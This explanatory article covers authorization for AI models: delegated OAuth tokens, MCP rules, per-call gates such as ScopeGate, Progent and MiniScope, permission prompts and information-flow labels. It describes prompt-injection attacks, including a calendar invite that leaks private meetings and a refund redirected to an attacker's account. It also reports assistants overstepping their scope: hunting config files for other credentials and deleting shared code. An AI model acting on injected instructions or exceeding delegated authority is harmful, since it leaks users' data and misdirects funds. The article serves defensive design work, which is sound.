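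The logs that companies keep to supervise assistants create the same problem. One entry showing that Alice's assistant looked up a clinic's address reveals little, but a year of entries could show when she was ill, whom she met and where she traveled. South warns that the traceability needed for audits can produce such sensitive profiles. Cryptographic methods could let an assistant prove that it is authorized to access medical data without revealing its identity, but South says they are still hard to fit into existing identity standards and regulations.

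## Delegating less: whose credential, what scope, for how long

An assistant can't disclose or combine records that it can't open. If Alice's assistant can open only her calendar while it looks for a free hour, it can't use payroll totals to work out Bob's salary.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. One is *least privilege*: every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder offer the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so if a design violates one, its developers should check whether the violation matters.

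### Three limits on one request

A service that receives a delegated token already applies two limits, Alice's own rights and the scope she granted. Least privilege adds the needs of the current task. If U is what the user may do, A is what the assistant may do and T is what the task needs, the assistant's effective permission should be

U ∩ A ∩ T.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find an hour on Thursday when she and Bob are both free, and to book a room.

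- U = {see when Alice is busy, see when Bob is busy, read Alice's events, add events to Alice's calendar, book a room}
- A = {see when Alice is busy, see when Bob is busy, read Alice's events, read Bob's events, add events to Alice's calendar}
- T = {see when Alice is busy, see when Bob is busy, book a room}
- U ∩ A ∩ T = {see when Alice is busy, see when Bob is busy}

The assistant can find the hour, but Alice has to book the room herself because the company has not authorized the assistant to do it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an operator may prohibit something a user asks for, and may also offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. Here, the assistant has permission to read Bob's events because Bob uses it too, but it must not read them for Alice's request because she doesn't have the right to that access.

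Limiting the token to what the task needs removes two more privileges, reading Alice's events and adding new ones. Gemini used these two in Miggo's attack. If the token had let Gemini see only when Alice was busy, it would also have kept the invitation's description out of the context window, so Gemini would never have read the sender's instructions.

T is the hardest of the three sets to determine because, like the initial privileges in Gallo's scheme, someone has to infer it from what Alice typed. If the model infers T after reading a stranger's email, the stranger can influence the result, so the runtime should set T before the model reads any mail. That is impossible for a request like "deal with anything urgent in my inbox", because nobody knows what the task needs until the assistant has read the mail.

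### Acting as Alice or acting for Alice

A service also uses the token to identify who is making a request. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only Alice, so the calendar service cannot tell the assistant from her. With delegation, the token identifies both Alice, whose rights apply, and the assistant, which is using them.

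Impersonation is convenient because an existing service needs no new rules for assistants, but the service then can't treat the assistant differently from the user. Some companies want Alice to read her confidential email while keeping Copilot out of it. A mail service that receives only Alice's name can't enforce that rule, so the company has to rely on Copilot to enforce it, and Copilot failed to do so in early 2026. South argues that delegation should replace impersonation.

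Naming the assistant does not reduce what it can do, though. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can be limited to a narrow scope, a short lifetime or a single use. A narrow impersonation token could do less harm than a delegation token that gives access to Alice's whole mailbox.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits a particular call. Suppose Alice has signed in to a scheduling assistant, and its runtime holds a token with access to several services. She asks when she is free on Thursday.

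1. The runtime sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents Alice, and an *actor token*, which represents the assistant. The standard makes the actor token optional, but without one the exchange can produce only impersonation.
2. The runtime names the service it wants to call and the scope it wants there.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Alice. Her token may contain a field called "may_act" that names the assistant, which the server can use in its decision.
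4. The server issues a new token for the calendar service.
5. The runtime presents the new token to the calendar service, which checks it and applies Alice's own rights.

A simplified version of the new token contains these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Company login server | Who issued the token |
| sub | Alice | Whose rights apply |
| act | Scheduling assistant | Who is acting for her |
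| aud | Calendar service | Which service should accept it (the OAuth sense of "audience") |
| scope | See free and busy times | What it allows |
| exp | 10:01:00 | When it expires |

In one of the standard's examples, a service receives a token that lasts 60 seconds. If the runtime received such a token, a thief who found it in a log hours later could not use it. An attacker already controlling the assistant would still have a minute, which is enough for many automated calls.

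The signed fields also provide better evidence than impersonation, where the log would show only Alice. If the calendar service logs these fields with each request, an investigator can show that the company's login server authorized the scheduling assistant to see Alice's free and busy times, and that someone used this authorization at 10:00:20.

But the log can't show that Alice wanted the call, because its fields would be identical if a stranger's invitation had prompted it. The log also may not prove that the assistant made the call, because many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. To prevent another program from using a token, the authorization server can bind it to one program, which then has to prove its identity each time it uses the token.

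Token exchange doesn't guarantee least privilege either, because the standard permits a narrower scope but doesn't require one. In its impersonation example, the new token lasts an hour and keeps all three scopes of the original. The original token also stays valid after the exchange, so anyone who steals it from the runtime gets its full access. And if the authorization server doesn't require programs to identify themselves, a thief can exchange a stolen token for new ones.

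Revoking the original token does not necessarily cancel the new one, because Jones and colleagues leave that decision to each implementation. If Alice disconnects the assistant ten seconds after an exchange, a one-minute token may keep working for another 50 seconds and a one-hour token for almost an hour.

### How authority leaks between assistants

Assistants can also pass work to other assistants. Suppose Alice asks a planning assistant to arrange a trip. The planning assistant reads her mail and calendar to find the dates, then asks a hotel assistant to search for a room. The hotel assistant needs the dates, the city and permission to use a search service.

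If the planning assistant forwards its own token, the hotel assistant can read Alice's mail too, although it doesn't need to. The hotel assistant also reads hotel websites, where a stranger could have hidden instructions to open her mail. If the planning assistant exchanged its token for one that worked only with the search service, hidden instructions could still spoil the search, but the hotel assistant could not use the token to open her mail.

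Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested this difference in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. They generated 2,000 random cases in which an attacker had taken over an assistant further down the chain. With a forwarded token, the attacker could perform all 8,100 actions in every case. With a token limited to the delegated task, the attacker could perform an average of 1.5. The researchers acknowledge that the reduction is this large because they made the environment large and the tasks small. More usefully, they found that adding services to the environment didn't increase what the limited token could reach.

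A token can record the chain by placing one "act" field inside another. Here the token would name Alice as the subject, the hotel assistant as the current actor and the planning assistant as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues require a service to ignore earlier actors when it decides on access, so if the company had forbidden the planning assistant to book hotels, the hotel service could not use the record to refuse a booking. The authorization server would have to apply that limit when it issued the new token.

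Another approach is to use a credential that its holder can narrow. Anyone holding a macaroon, a type of token, can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. Like Hardy's capabilities, a macaroon carries the permission with it.

Narrowing Alice's token does not limit authority that an assistant gets elsewhere. The hotel assistant might have a service account that can open every employee's travel history. The planning assistant could then ask it for Bob's trips and receive records that Alice is not allowed to see. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the planning assistant making the request instead of a user.

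### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The July 28 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases its rules on OAuth. An MCP server offers tools to an assistant and often calls another service to carry them out. Authorization is optional, and the rules apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's own machine and uses a direct connection gets its credentials from its local environment instead.

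When the assistant's client software requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. Suppose Alice connects her assistant to a recipe server and a calendar server, and both rely on her company's login server. Without these rules, whoever ran the recipe server could try the token it received on her calendar. The protection works only if the login server supports tying tokens to a single MCP server.

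An MCP server also must not pass the client's token on to another service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that call, issued by the other service's authorization server. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarded tokens can let programs bypass monitoring and usage limits, and can cause requests to be logged under the wrong identity.

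This rule does not specify whose rights the second token carries. If a calendar server uses a service account, Bob could still get Alice's full entry. South reported in October 2025 that servers often handled this step with custom code because the protocol had not fully standardized it.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guidance on MCP, the authorization server determines who someone is and what they were granted. The MCP server still has to check that the token is valid there and that its own policy allows the call.

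The protocol's guidance describes another confused deputy attack, which reuses Alice's consent. Some MCP servers use one fixed identity with an outside service, whichever assistant is connecting. After Alice approves the connection, the outside service may store a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again. If an attacker registers a program with the same MCP server and gets her to follow a link, the cookie causes the outside service to skip the consent screen. The attacker's program can then gain access as Alice. To prevent this, the MCP server must get her approval for each program separately.

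An assistant's permissions can also grow over a day's work. A client should begin with only the scopes it needs. If it later tries something its token does not cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. Suppose Alice's assistant reads her calendar in the morning and, at noon, gets permission to add an event. When she asks at 2 p.m. whether she is free, the assistant still has permission to add events, although it doesn't need that permission to answer her.

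Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes keeping earlier scopes as a clarification that helps assistants with long tasks, and says the July revision adds no fundamentally new authorization concepts. Keeping the earlier scopes spares users repeated approvals. A runtime could do this and still limit each task by exchanging the token with accumulated scopes for a narrower one before each request, if the authorization server supports such exchanges.

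These rules help only where developers apply them. In a study cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Gaps in frameworks and standards

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything a model produces, then ask whether the surrounding software still confines the assistant to the authority its user delegated. They list eight requirements for confining it this way and compare existing frameworks and standards with them. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this kind of enforcement.

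The paper reports that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building assistants, meet none of the eight requirements by default. Its evidence comes from running a scripted assistant in LangGraph and inspecting the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so the result mostly shows how much developers have to add.

The table gives their ratings for token exchange, MCP and macaroons.

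| Requirement | Token exchange | MCP | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Only narrow authority at each hop | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tie the token to one program | No | Partly | Partly |
| Keep tokens short-lived | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Conflicting ratings | No |
| Revoke authority promptly | No | Conflicting ratings | Partly |
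| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | Partly | Conflicting ratings | No |
| Decide on access outside the model | No | Partly | Yes |

The ratings reflect the researchers' reading of each specification, and some are debatable. The researchers rate MCP twice, once among the frameworks and once among the standards, and the two sets of ratings differ on three requirements. Their "yes" for short-lived tokens is also generous, because the July revision only recommends them. Still, the specifications support the main finding: MCP has no rule that narrows authority from one assistant to the next, and token exchange makes narrowing optional.

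Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, in about 160 lines of code, that issues narrow tokens and checks every call. It blocked the four kinds of attack they tested and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, so they expect the main burden to be running the extra infrastructure. They tested their own code, without a live model and outside the frameworks they had criticized, and have not released it.

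In one of the four attacks, a confused deputy misuses authority it legitimately holds. The broker checks whether a token is genuine, whether the right program is using it, and whether the call is within the token's limits. It can therefore stop this kind of misuse only when the call exceeds those limits.

South also notes that there is still no clear way to narrow authority as it passes along a chain of assistants. NIST's work on the subject is at an earlier stage than the technical standards. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues sets no requirements for developers.

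### Limits of narrow tokens

Scopes are usually much broader than tasks. Suppose Alice asks her assistant for the departure time in an airline's confirmation email. The assistant needs to read one message, but a scope such as "read mail" gives it access to the whole mailbox, including any password reset links. A mail service could define narrower scopes, but it couldn't anticipate every request, and each new scope would be one more item for Alice to understand on a consent screen.

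Asking Alice to approve every task separately would soon become impractical. If she gave her assistant 20 tasks a day and each involved three services, she would see 60 requests a day, or 15,000 in a working year of 250 days. South warns that people who face thousands of such requests will approve them by reflex. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that protection should be easy to use and match how people think about their goals, because people make mistakes when they have to translate those goals into a very different language. For example, Alice wants to find a flight time but has to decide which mailbox permissions to grant.

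The usual ways of reducing these requests give the assistant more access. The MCP guidance recommends that a server ask for related scopes together, but warns against bundling unrelated ones. If the server doesn't specify scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists. The guidance justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, and that the user and the authorization server can decide at the consent screen. But a tired user is unlikely to make that decision well. South suggests that companies let administrators set central policies, which would spare employees most of the prompts. Those policies would have to be broad enough for many people's tasks, and South acknowledges that approving flexible assistants in advance conflicts with least privilege.

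Short lifetimes create a similar conflict. If tokens last one minute, an assistant that watches for cheaper flights all week needs a way to get new ones while Alice is away. OAuth provides refresh tokens for this purpose, and Tabata considers them particularly important for long-running work. But whoever steals a refresh token may be able to keep obtaining access tokens, so the runtime has to protect the refresh token more carefully than an access token.

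Some assistants work without scopes. An assistant that operates a web browser can click through Alice's mail in a session where she is already signed in. South notes that such assistants bypass the authorization controls built for programs. The mail service handles this as an ordinary session with all of Alice's rights.

Even an ideal token would not have prevented every version of the calendar attack. Suppose Alice had asked Gemini to summarize her day and add an hour of preparation before her first meeting. That task needs both permissions the attack used, so a one-minute token limited to those two operations would still have let Gemini put the summary of her private meetings in the new event's description. Software could distinguish that call from the one Alice wanted only by examining its arguments, including the description Gemini wrote.

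## Checking each action outside the model

A program between the model and its tools can examine a call's arguments before running it. This follows a principle Saltzer and Schroeder call *complete mediation*, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. To do this, the system needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder are also skeptical of reusing the results of earlier checks to save time, because the requester's authority may have changed.

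Surapani and colleagues apply this principle when the assistant calls a tool. A credential issued when Alice signed in shows that the assistant may use her mailbox, but not whether it may send a particular message to a particular person.

### A permitted tool and the wrong account

Suppose a shop's support assistant can issue refunds. A customer who paid from account 2204 asks for her $40 back. While handling the request, the assistant reads a web page containing hidden instructions, and the model proposes a refund of $40 to account 7731.

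Many systems would run this call. *Capability gating* decides in advance which tools an assistant may call, and the refund tool is on the list. The runtime may also check the format of the arguments, but 40 is a valid amount and 7731 looks like any other account number. *Per-call authorization* checks the actual arguments of each call before allowing it. It would compare 7731 with the account that paid for the order and refuse the refund. Meta's recovery tool needed this kind of check on email addresses, but the check didn't work.

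Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that a runtime without per-call authorization becomes a confused deputy, because it accepts the model's well-formed arguments as sufficient authority. Gating tools is still useful, since an assistant without a refund tool can't refund anyone, but it doesn't help a shop that wants its assistant to issue refunds.

### What three toolkits check by default

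Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, examined the public source code of three toolkits for building assistants. The goal was to find out whether each toolkit, by default, checks a call's argument values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the arguments have the right format | Any rule about argument values, or a request for human approval |
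| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Any rule about argument values, or a request for human approval |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the scope of the shop's Stripe key | Any rule about the amount, customer or web address in a payment call |

All three frameworks could limit which tools a model could call, but by default none checked whether the argument values in each call were authorized. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call and changed the account in a simulated payment system. A similar demonstration worked in LlamaIndex.

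The toolkits leave authorization to the developers who use them, so the paper does not present these results as software vulnerabilities. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service and could not inspect Stripe's remote server, which may run further checks. The practical danger is that a developer will assume a list of permitted tools covers authorization.

### How ScopeGate decides

The paper also introduces ScopeGate, a program that receives a proposed call and some trusted context and either allows or denies the call. It contains no language model. The shop's refund would go through these stages:

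1. *Scope.* ScopeGate checks that its policy covers the refund tool. It denies calls to any other tool, including one with a slightly misspelled name.
2. *Authorization.* For each restricted argument, ScopeGate checks that the value is on an approved list. Account 7731 isn't on the list, so it denies the call here.
3. *Money ceiling.* The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set limit.
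4. *Idempotency.* If the policy requires it, the trusted context must include an idempotency key. This is a unique value that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. *Default deny.* ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every stage. An error in the check also leads to a denial.

The last stage follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *fail-safe defaults*, which denies access unless it is explicitly permitted. People soon complain about a mistake in a list of permissions, because it usually blocks something legitimate, but they may not notice a mistake in a list of prohibitions, which usually allows something that should have been blocked.

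ScopeGate's prototype had a mistake of the second kind. Computers use a special value, NaN or "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. The prototype rejected an amount if it was greater than the ceiling. That test is false for NaN, so the prototype allowed it. The corrected version allows an amount only after confirming that it is within the range.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate in several ways:

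- None of 48 prepared attempts to get an unauthorized call past it succeeded. They included invisible characters, lookalike letters and unusual number formats.
- In an adaptive test, a GLM-5.2 model received ScopeGate's reasons for each denial and tried again, for 40 rounds. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.
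- ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate calls.

These samples are small, and the work is a preprint by one author who tested his own program. The test of legitimate calls is the weakest, because a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time. The refusal rate in a real shop would also depend on how complete its lists were, because a customer with a new bank account might not be on them.

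A list can also be too broad. If the shop approved the accounts of all its customers, the second stage would accept a refund to the wrong customer. To prevent this, the shop's software would have to build a separate list for each conversation from the order record. The money ceiling applies to only one call at a time, so with a $100 ceiling, fifty refunds of $90 could all pass if each had a valid key.

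### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

A check outside the model matters more if models often propose calls that it should refuse. Mellafe Zuvic compared 27 models using injected text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The mean rate of unauthorized attempts was 60.3% for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

The averages combine very different results. GPT-4o mini attempted the forbidden action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Some flagship models also had high rates. In a separate experiment, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28% with a crudely worded injection to 100% with one worded to fit the task.

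These figures count attempts. The models worked in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and no money or secret data left it. One author wrote all the scenarios, and each lasted a single turn, so the rates don't predict how often a shop's assistant would attempt a bad refund. They still suggest that a company choosing a cheaper model for a high volume of requests should rely less on the model to refuse.

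### Where the rules come from

A per-call check is only as reliable as the list it uses. If the model could edit the list of approved accounts, the web page that made it propose account 7731 could also make it add that account to the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even if the model only helped write it long before the conversation. The policy must also stay unchanged during the conversation.

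ScopeGate can check a call regardless of why the model proposed it. An attacker may have hidden instructions in a document, or someone may have tampered with the model so that a trigger phrase produces a harmful action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding assistant, adds two other causes, honest mistakes and overeager behavior. In one of its examples, an assistant hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials, which might have belonged to a different task. A rule against using those credentials would work whether the assistant was overeager or following an attacker's instructions. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal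 tests. OpenAI had, however, described GPT-6 Astra as an improvement in this respect.

### Policies for each task

Unlike a shop's payout accounts, the people Alice might legitimately want to email next month can't be listed in advance, so fixed rules for her assistant would either block ordinary requests or allow almost anything.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft a policy for each task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. In an example adapted from the paper, Alice asks her assistant to carry out the tasks in an email from Bob.

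1. The model drafts a policy from Alice's request before it reads any outside text. The policy allows only a search for Bob's email.
2. Bob's email asks for a summary of Alice's recent mail, sent to her on Slack. The model proposes rules that allow the assistant to read mail and send Slack messages. This expands the policy, so it requires approval.
3. The assistant looks up Alice's Slack name. The model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
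4. One of the recent emails contains instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. If they fool the model, it may propose a rule that allows this. That would be another expansion, which Alice can refuse.

A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

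The assistant's permissions can therefore shrink without approval but cannot grow.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the assistant remained about as good at its tasks. The first policy, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would have had to approve few of them.

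In these experiments, however, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's warnings had no effect. The 1.0% rate therefore mainly measures how well the model drafted the policies. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The researchers also excluded two attacks that tried to make the assistant prefer one legitimate hotel over another, because Progent isn't designed to stop them.

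*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its limits. The solver can detect this, but someone still has to refuse the change. That may be difficult, because Bob's request and the stranger's instructions both arrive by email and both lead to a request for more permissions. By Mellafe Zuvic's standard, letting a model expand its own limits is circular. This objection is weaker for Progent's first policy, which the model drafts from Alice's words alone. The model may misjudge what the task needs, but a stranger's email can't influence that policy.

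*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a stricter design for coding assistants, which fixes a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before any text from the project or a tool is available. Any other assistant that joins the task can only receive permissions within that ceiling. This removes the risk in Progent's later updates, but the ceiling would have to include Slack before the assistant read the email from Bob that calls for it.

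Progent also supports handwritten policies that no model-drafted rule can override. The shop could write the rules for its payout accounts by hand and let a model draft the rules for lookups and replies.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) sets permissions with a solver instead of having a model write the policy. The paper argues that a model can make things up or fall for an adaptive attack, and may misinterpret an instruction to grant as little access as possible. In MiniScope, the assistant lists the tools it plans to call. The solver then finds the least permissive set of the services' existing scopes that covers the plan, treating broader scopes as more sensitive. The user approves any new permissions, and ordinary software checks each call against them.

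The researchers generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When asked to choose the minimum permissions, proprietary language models were right in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. MiniScope slowed the assistant by no more than 7%. Its solver also found that six existing connections between assistants and services had more permissions than they needed.

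*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task may have more than one smallest set of permissions. Suppose an assistant needs to read Alice's own events and the calendar service accepts either of two scopes. One allows reading every calendar she can open, while the other allows reading and editing only her own. Neither scope includes the other, so someone has to decide whether access to colleagues' calendars is worse than the power to edit. MiniScope uses a formula to choose, but Alice might choose differently.

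MiniScope is also much less precise than Progent because it controls access at the level of scopes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still cause extra calls within a scope the user has granted. If Alice lets the assistant send mail, MiniScope doesn't check whether the recipient is Bob or a stranger. And if an attacker has influenced the model that produces the plan, the solver will find the least permissions for the wrong task, leaving Alice's approval as the main safeguard.

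### What people approve

Progent and MiniScope both prompt the user when an assistant needs more access, and Google requires confirmation for some risky calendar operations. Confirmation can add a second check by a person whom the attacker has not influenced, but that person needs enough information to make a decision.

To judge the request in Miggo's attack, Alice would have needed to see the event's description and who could read it, not just the question "Create this event?" The runtime should take these details from the call itself, because a misled model could describe a harmful call as routine. After she approves, the runtime should run exactly the call it displayed, so that the model can't change the description or who can read it without her approval.

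Even a complete permission prompt doesn't protect users who approve it without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code; the company's earlier figure was 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that people approve without reading. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

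The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published while making an automated alternative the default. Still, people paying less attention as prompts accumulate would explain the decline within sessions, and other data from Anthropic fits this explanation. Some 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Clicking "don't ask again" also relies on a remembered check, which Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

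Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for tasks. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and describe the work in terms people understand, so one useful question about a whole task may protect users better than many questions about its steps. MiniScope asks about groups of related tools to reduce the number of questions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, its confirmation rate still ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the user.

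Anthropic's automated alternative, auto mode, uses a second model to review actions that are not on a list of safe ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The second model sees the user's messages and the proposed calls, but not the assistant's explanations or tool results. This keeps the assistant from persuading the second model to make a bad decision, and it keeps most injected text out of the second model's input.

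The reviewer still makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistakenly treated the action as approved by the user. In one incident at the company, an assistant misinterpreted an instruction and deleted versions of a project's code on a shared server. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of important systems.

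Auto mode's record against injected instructions is harder to judge. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models failed with auto mode on. But with permission checks turned off and no additional safeguards, attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode could have improved the results only slightly. The evaluators had also optimized the attacks against an older model.

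A reviewing model can judge cases that no written rule covers, such as whether "clean up the project" includes deleting a shared file. A fixed rule is better where the company already knows the right answer, as the shop does with its payout accounts. Human review is most useful for the few decisions that neither the model nor a rule can make reliably.

### Reads and replies

These checks work best for actions that change something outside the assistant, such as making a payment or deleting a file, but private data can leak without such a change.

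Surapani and colleagues count every read as an action that needs authorization. Designers often make exceptions, because reading is common and doesn't change the data. Auto mode allows file reads without sending them to the reviewing model, and the AgentDojo tests of Progent allowed commonly used read-only tools for every task. But a read copies data into the context window, where it can influence later calls and appear in an answer. Even if the runtime checks every read, it can miss a disclosure that comes from combining them, because each may be legitimate on its own. In the salary example, no single read shows that the three facts together disclose Bob's pay.

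An assistant may answer without calling a tool. ScopeGate does not restrict the text an assistant returns to its user, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not either. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image address in Copilot's answer, so a gate on Copilot's tools would have had no outgoing call to block.

Checking a message's arguments also has limits. When Maya's assistant emailed Ethan, a per-call rule could have confirmed his address, but the body of the email was one block of text, and nothing marked the sentence about Julian's misdemeanor as part of a background check.

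## Controlling where private data can flow

To keep Julian's record out of that email, Maya's assistant would have needed to track where the sentence came from and who may read it. Software can do this, but it takes considerable work, so it helps to ask first whether an attacker could use the assistant to steal data at all. Willison (2025) gives a simple test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can steal data through an assistant if it can read private data, takes in content the attacker may have written, and can send data out. The attacker can then put instructions in that content for what data to fetch and where to send it.

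### Taking away one of three abilities

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a limit for developers. An assistant should have at most two of three properties within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task requires all three and the assistant can't start again with an empty context window, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

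| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | An attacker's text or images could reach the model | The assistant can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Private data | The assistant has access to the user's private data | The assistant has access to private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect outside | The assistant can communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data | The assistant can communicate externally or change state |
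| What to do | Never combine all three | Combine at most two, or supervise the assistant |

The broader wording matters in Miggo's calendar attack. The summary of Alice's meetings never left Google Calendar, so a developer looking for external communication might overlook event creation, which clearly changes state. The Rule of Two also covers the shop assistant that refunds the wrong account, although nobody steals data in that case. Neither rule would have prevented Maya's email, because that leak didn't require an attacker.

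Meta applies its rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that summarizes new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. It needs all three properties, so a developer has to restrict one of them:

- *Untrusted content.* Email-Bot could read only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. Alice would get no summaries of mail from new customers, and someone who took over a friend's account could still send instructions.
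- *Private data.* Email-Bot could run in a test environment without any real mail. This is safe, but no use to Alice.
- *Effect outside.* Email-Bot could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

Restricting outgoing messages is the most practical choice. Willison also says in a later post that the routes for sending data out are generally the easiest of the three to remove. But this restriction leaves Alice with an assistant that mostly writes drafts. She has to read them carefully, but most of the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment let a dangerous command through. A list of trusted recipients would probably include her colleagues, and in the calendar attack a colleague could be the one reading her private meetings.

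Meta also lets an assistant switch properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works better for research than for correspondence, where the assistant keeps alternating between reading and replying.

Both rules apply to the assistant as a whole. Once Email-Bot has read a spam message, they treat telling Bob where to meet for lunch the same as forwarding the entire inbox to a stranger. The runtime has to track the data itself to allow the first and block the second.

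### How labels combine

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. Computer scientists have used the method since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to assistants, using two kinds of label.

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it. A secrecy label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but it can also list the people who may read the data. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Trusted and untrusted text together make untrusted text. For lists of readers, the result is the intersection. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then a summary of both has the label

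{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

Nobody can reliably tell which words in a context window influenced a model's output, so the runtime treats all of them as if they did. The approach of Siu and colleagues would need an oracle to trace an action back to the text that influenced it. Labels avoid the need for an oracle, but they restrict more than necessary when most of the text had no influence.

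The runtime checks each tool call against one or both of two rules:

- *Trusted action.* A call with consequences may run only if the decision to make it, and any arguments that matter, came from trusted data.
- *Permitted flow.* A call that sends data may run only if everyone who can see the result may read the data. If R is the set of people who can see it and S is the set on the data's label, the rule is R ⊆ S.

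In a shared channel, the permitted-flow rule and Kolhe's intersection rule allow the same answers, because both require every member to have access to every document used to produce the answer. Kolhe's rule limits what the assistant may retrieve, whereas labels let it read the team budget to answer Alice privately, and the runtime blocks the figures only if they would go to Bob.

### The calendar attack with labels

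Suppose Gemini's runtime had kept such labels when Alice asked whether she was free. Her colleagues can see the details of her ordinary meetings, but she has marked the cardiologist appointment private. A colleague has also sent her the invitation with hidden instructions. The context window starts with her question, so it is labeled trusted and public. That label changes as the calendar entries arrive.

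| What enters the context window | Label of the new data | Label of the whole window |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's question | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| Meetings she entered herself | Trusted; Alice and colleagues | Trusted; Alice and colleagues |
| The cardiologist appointment | Trusted; Alice | Trusted; Alice |
| The colleague's invitation | Untrusted; Alice and colleagues | Untrusted; Alice |

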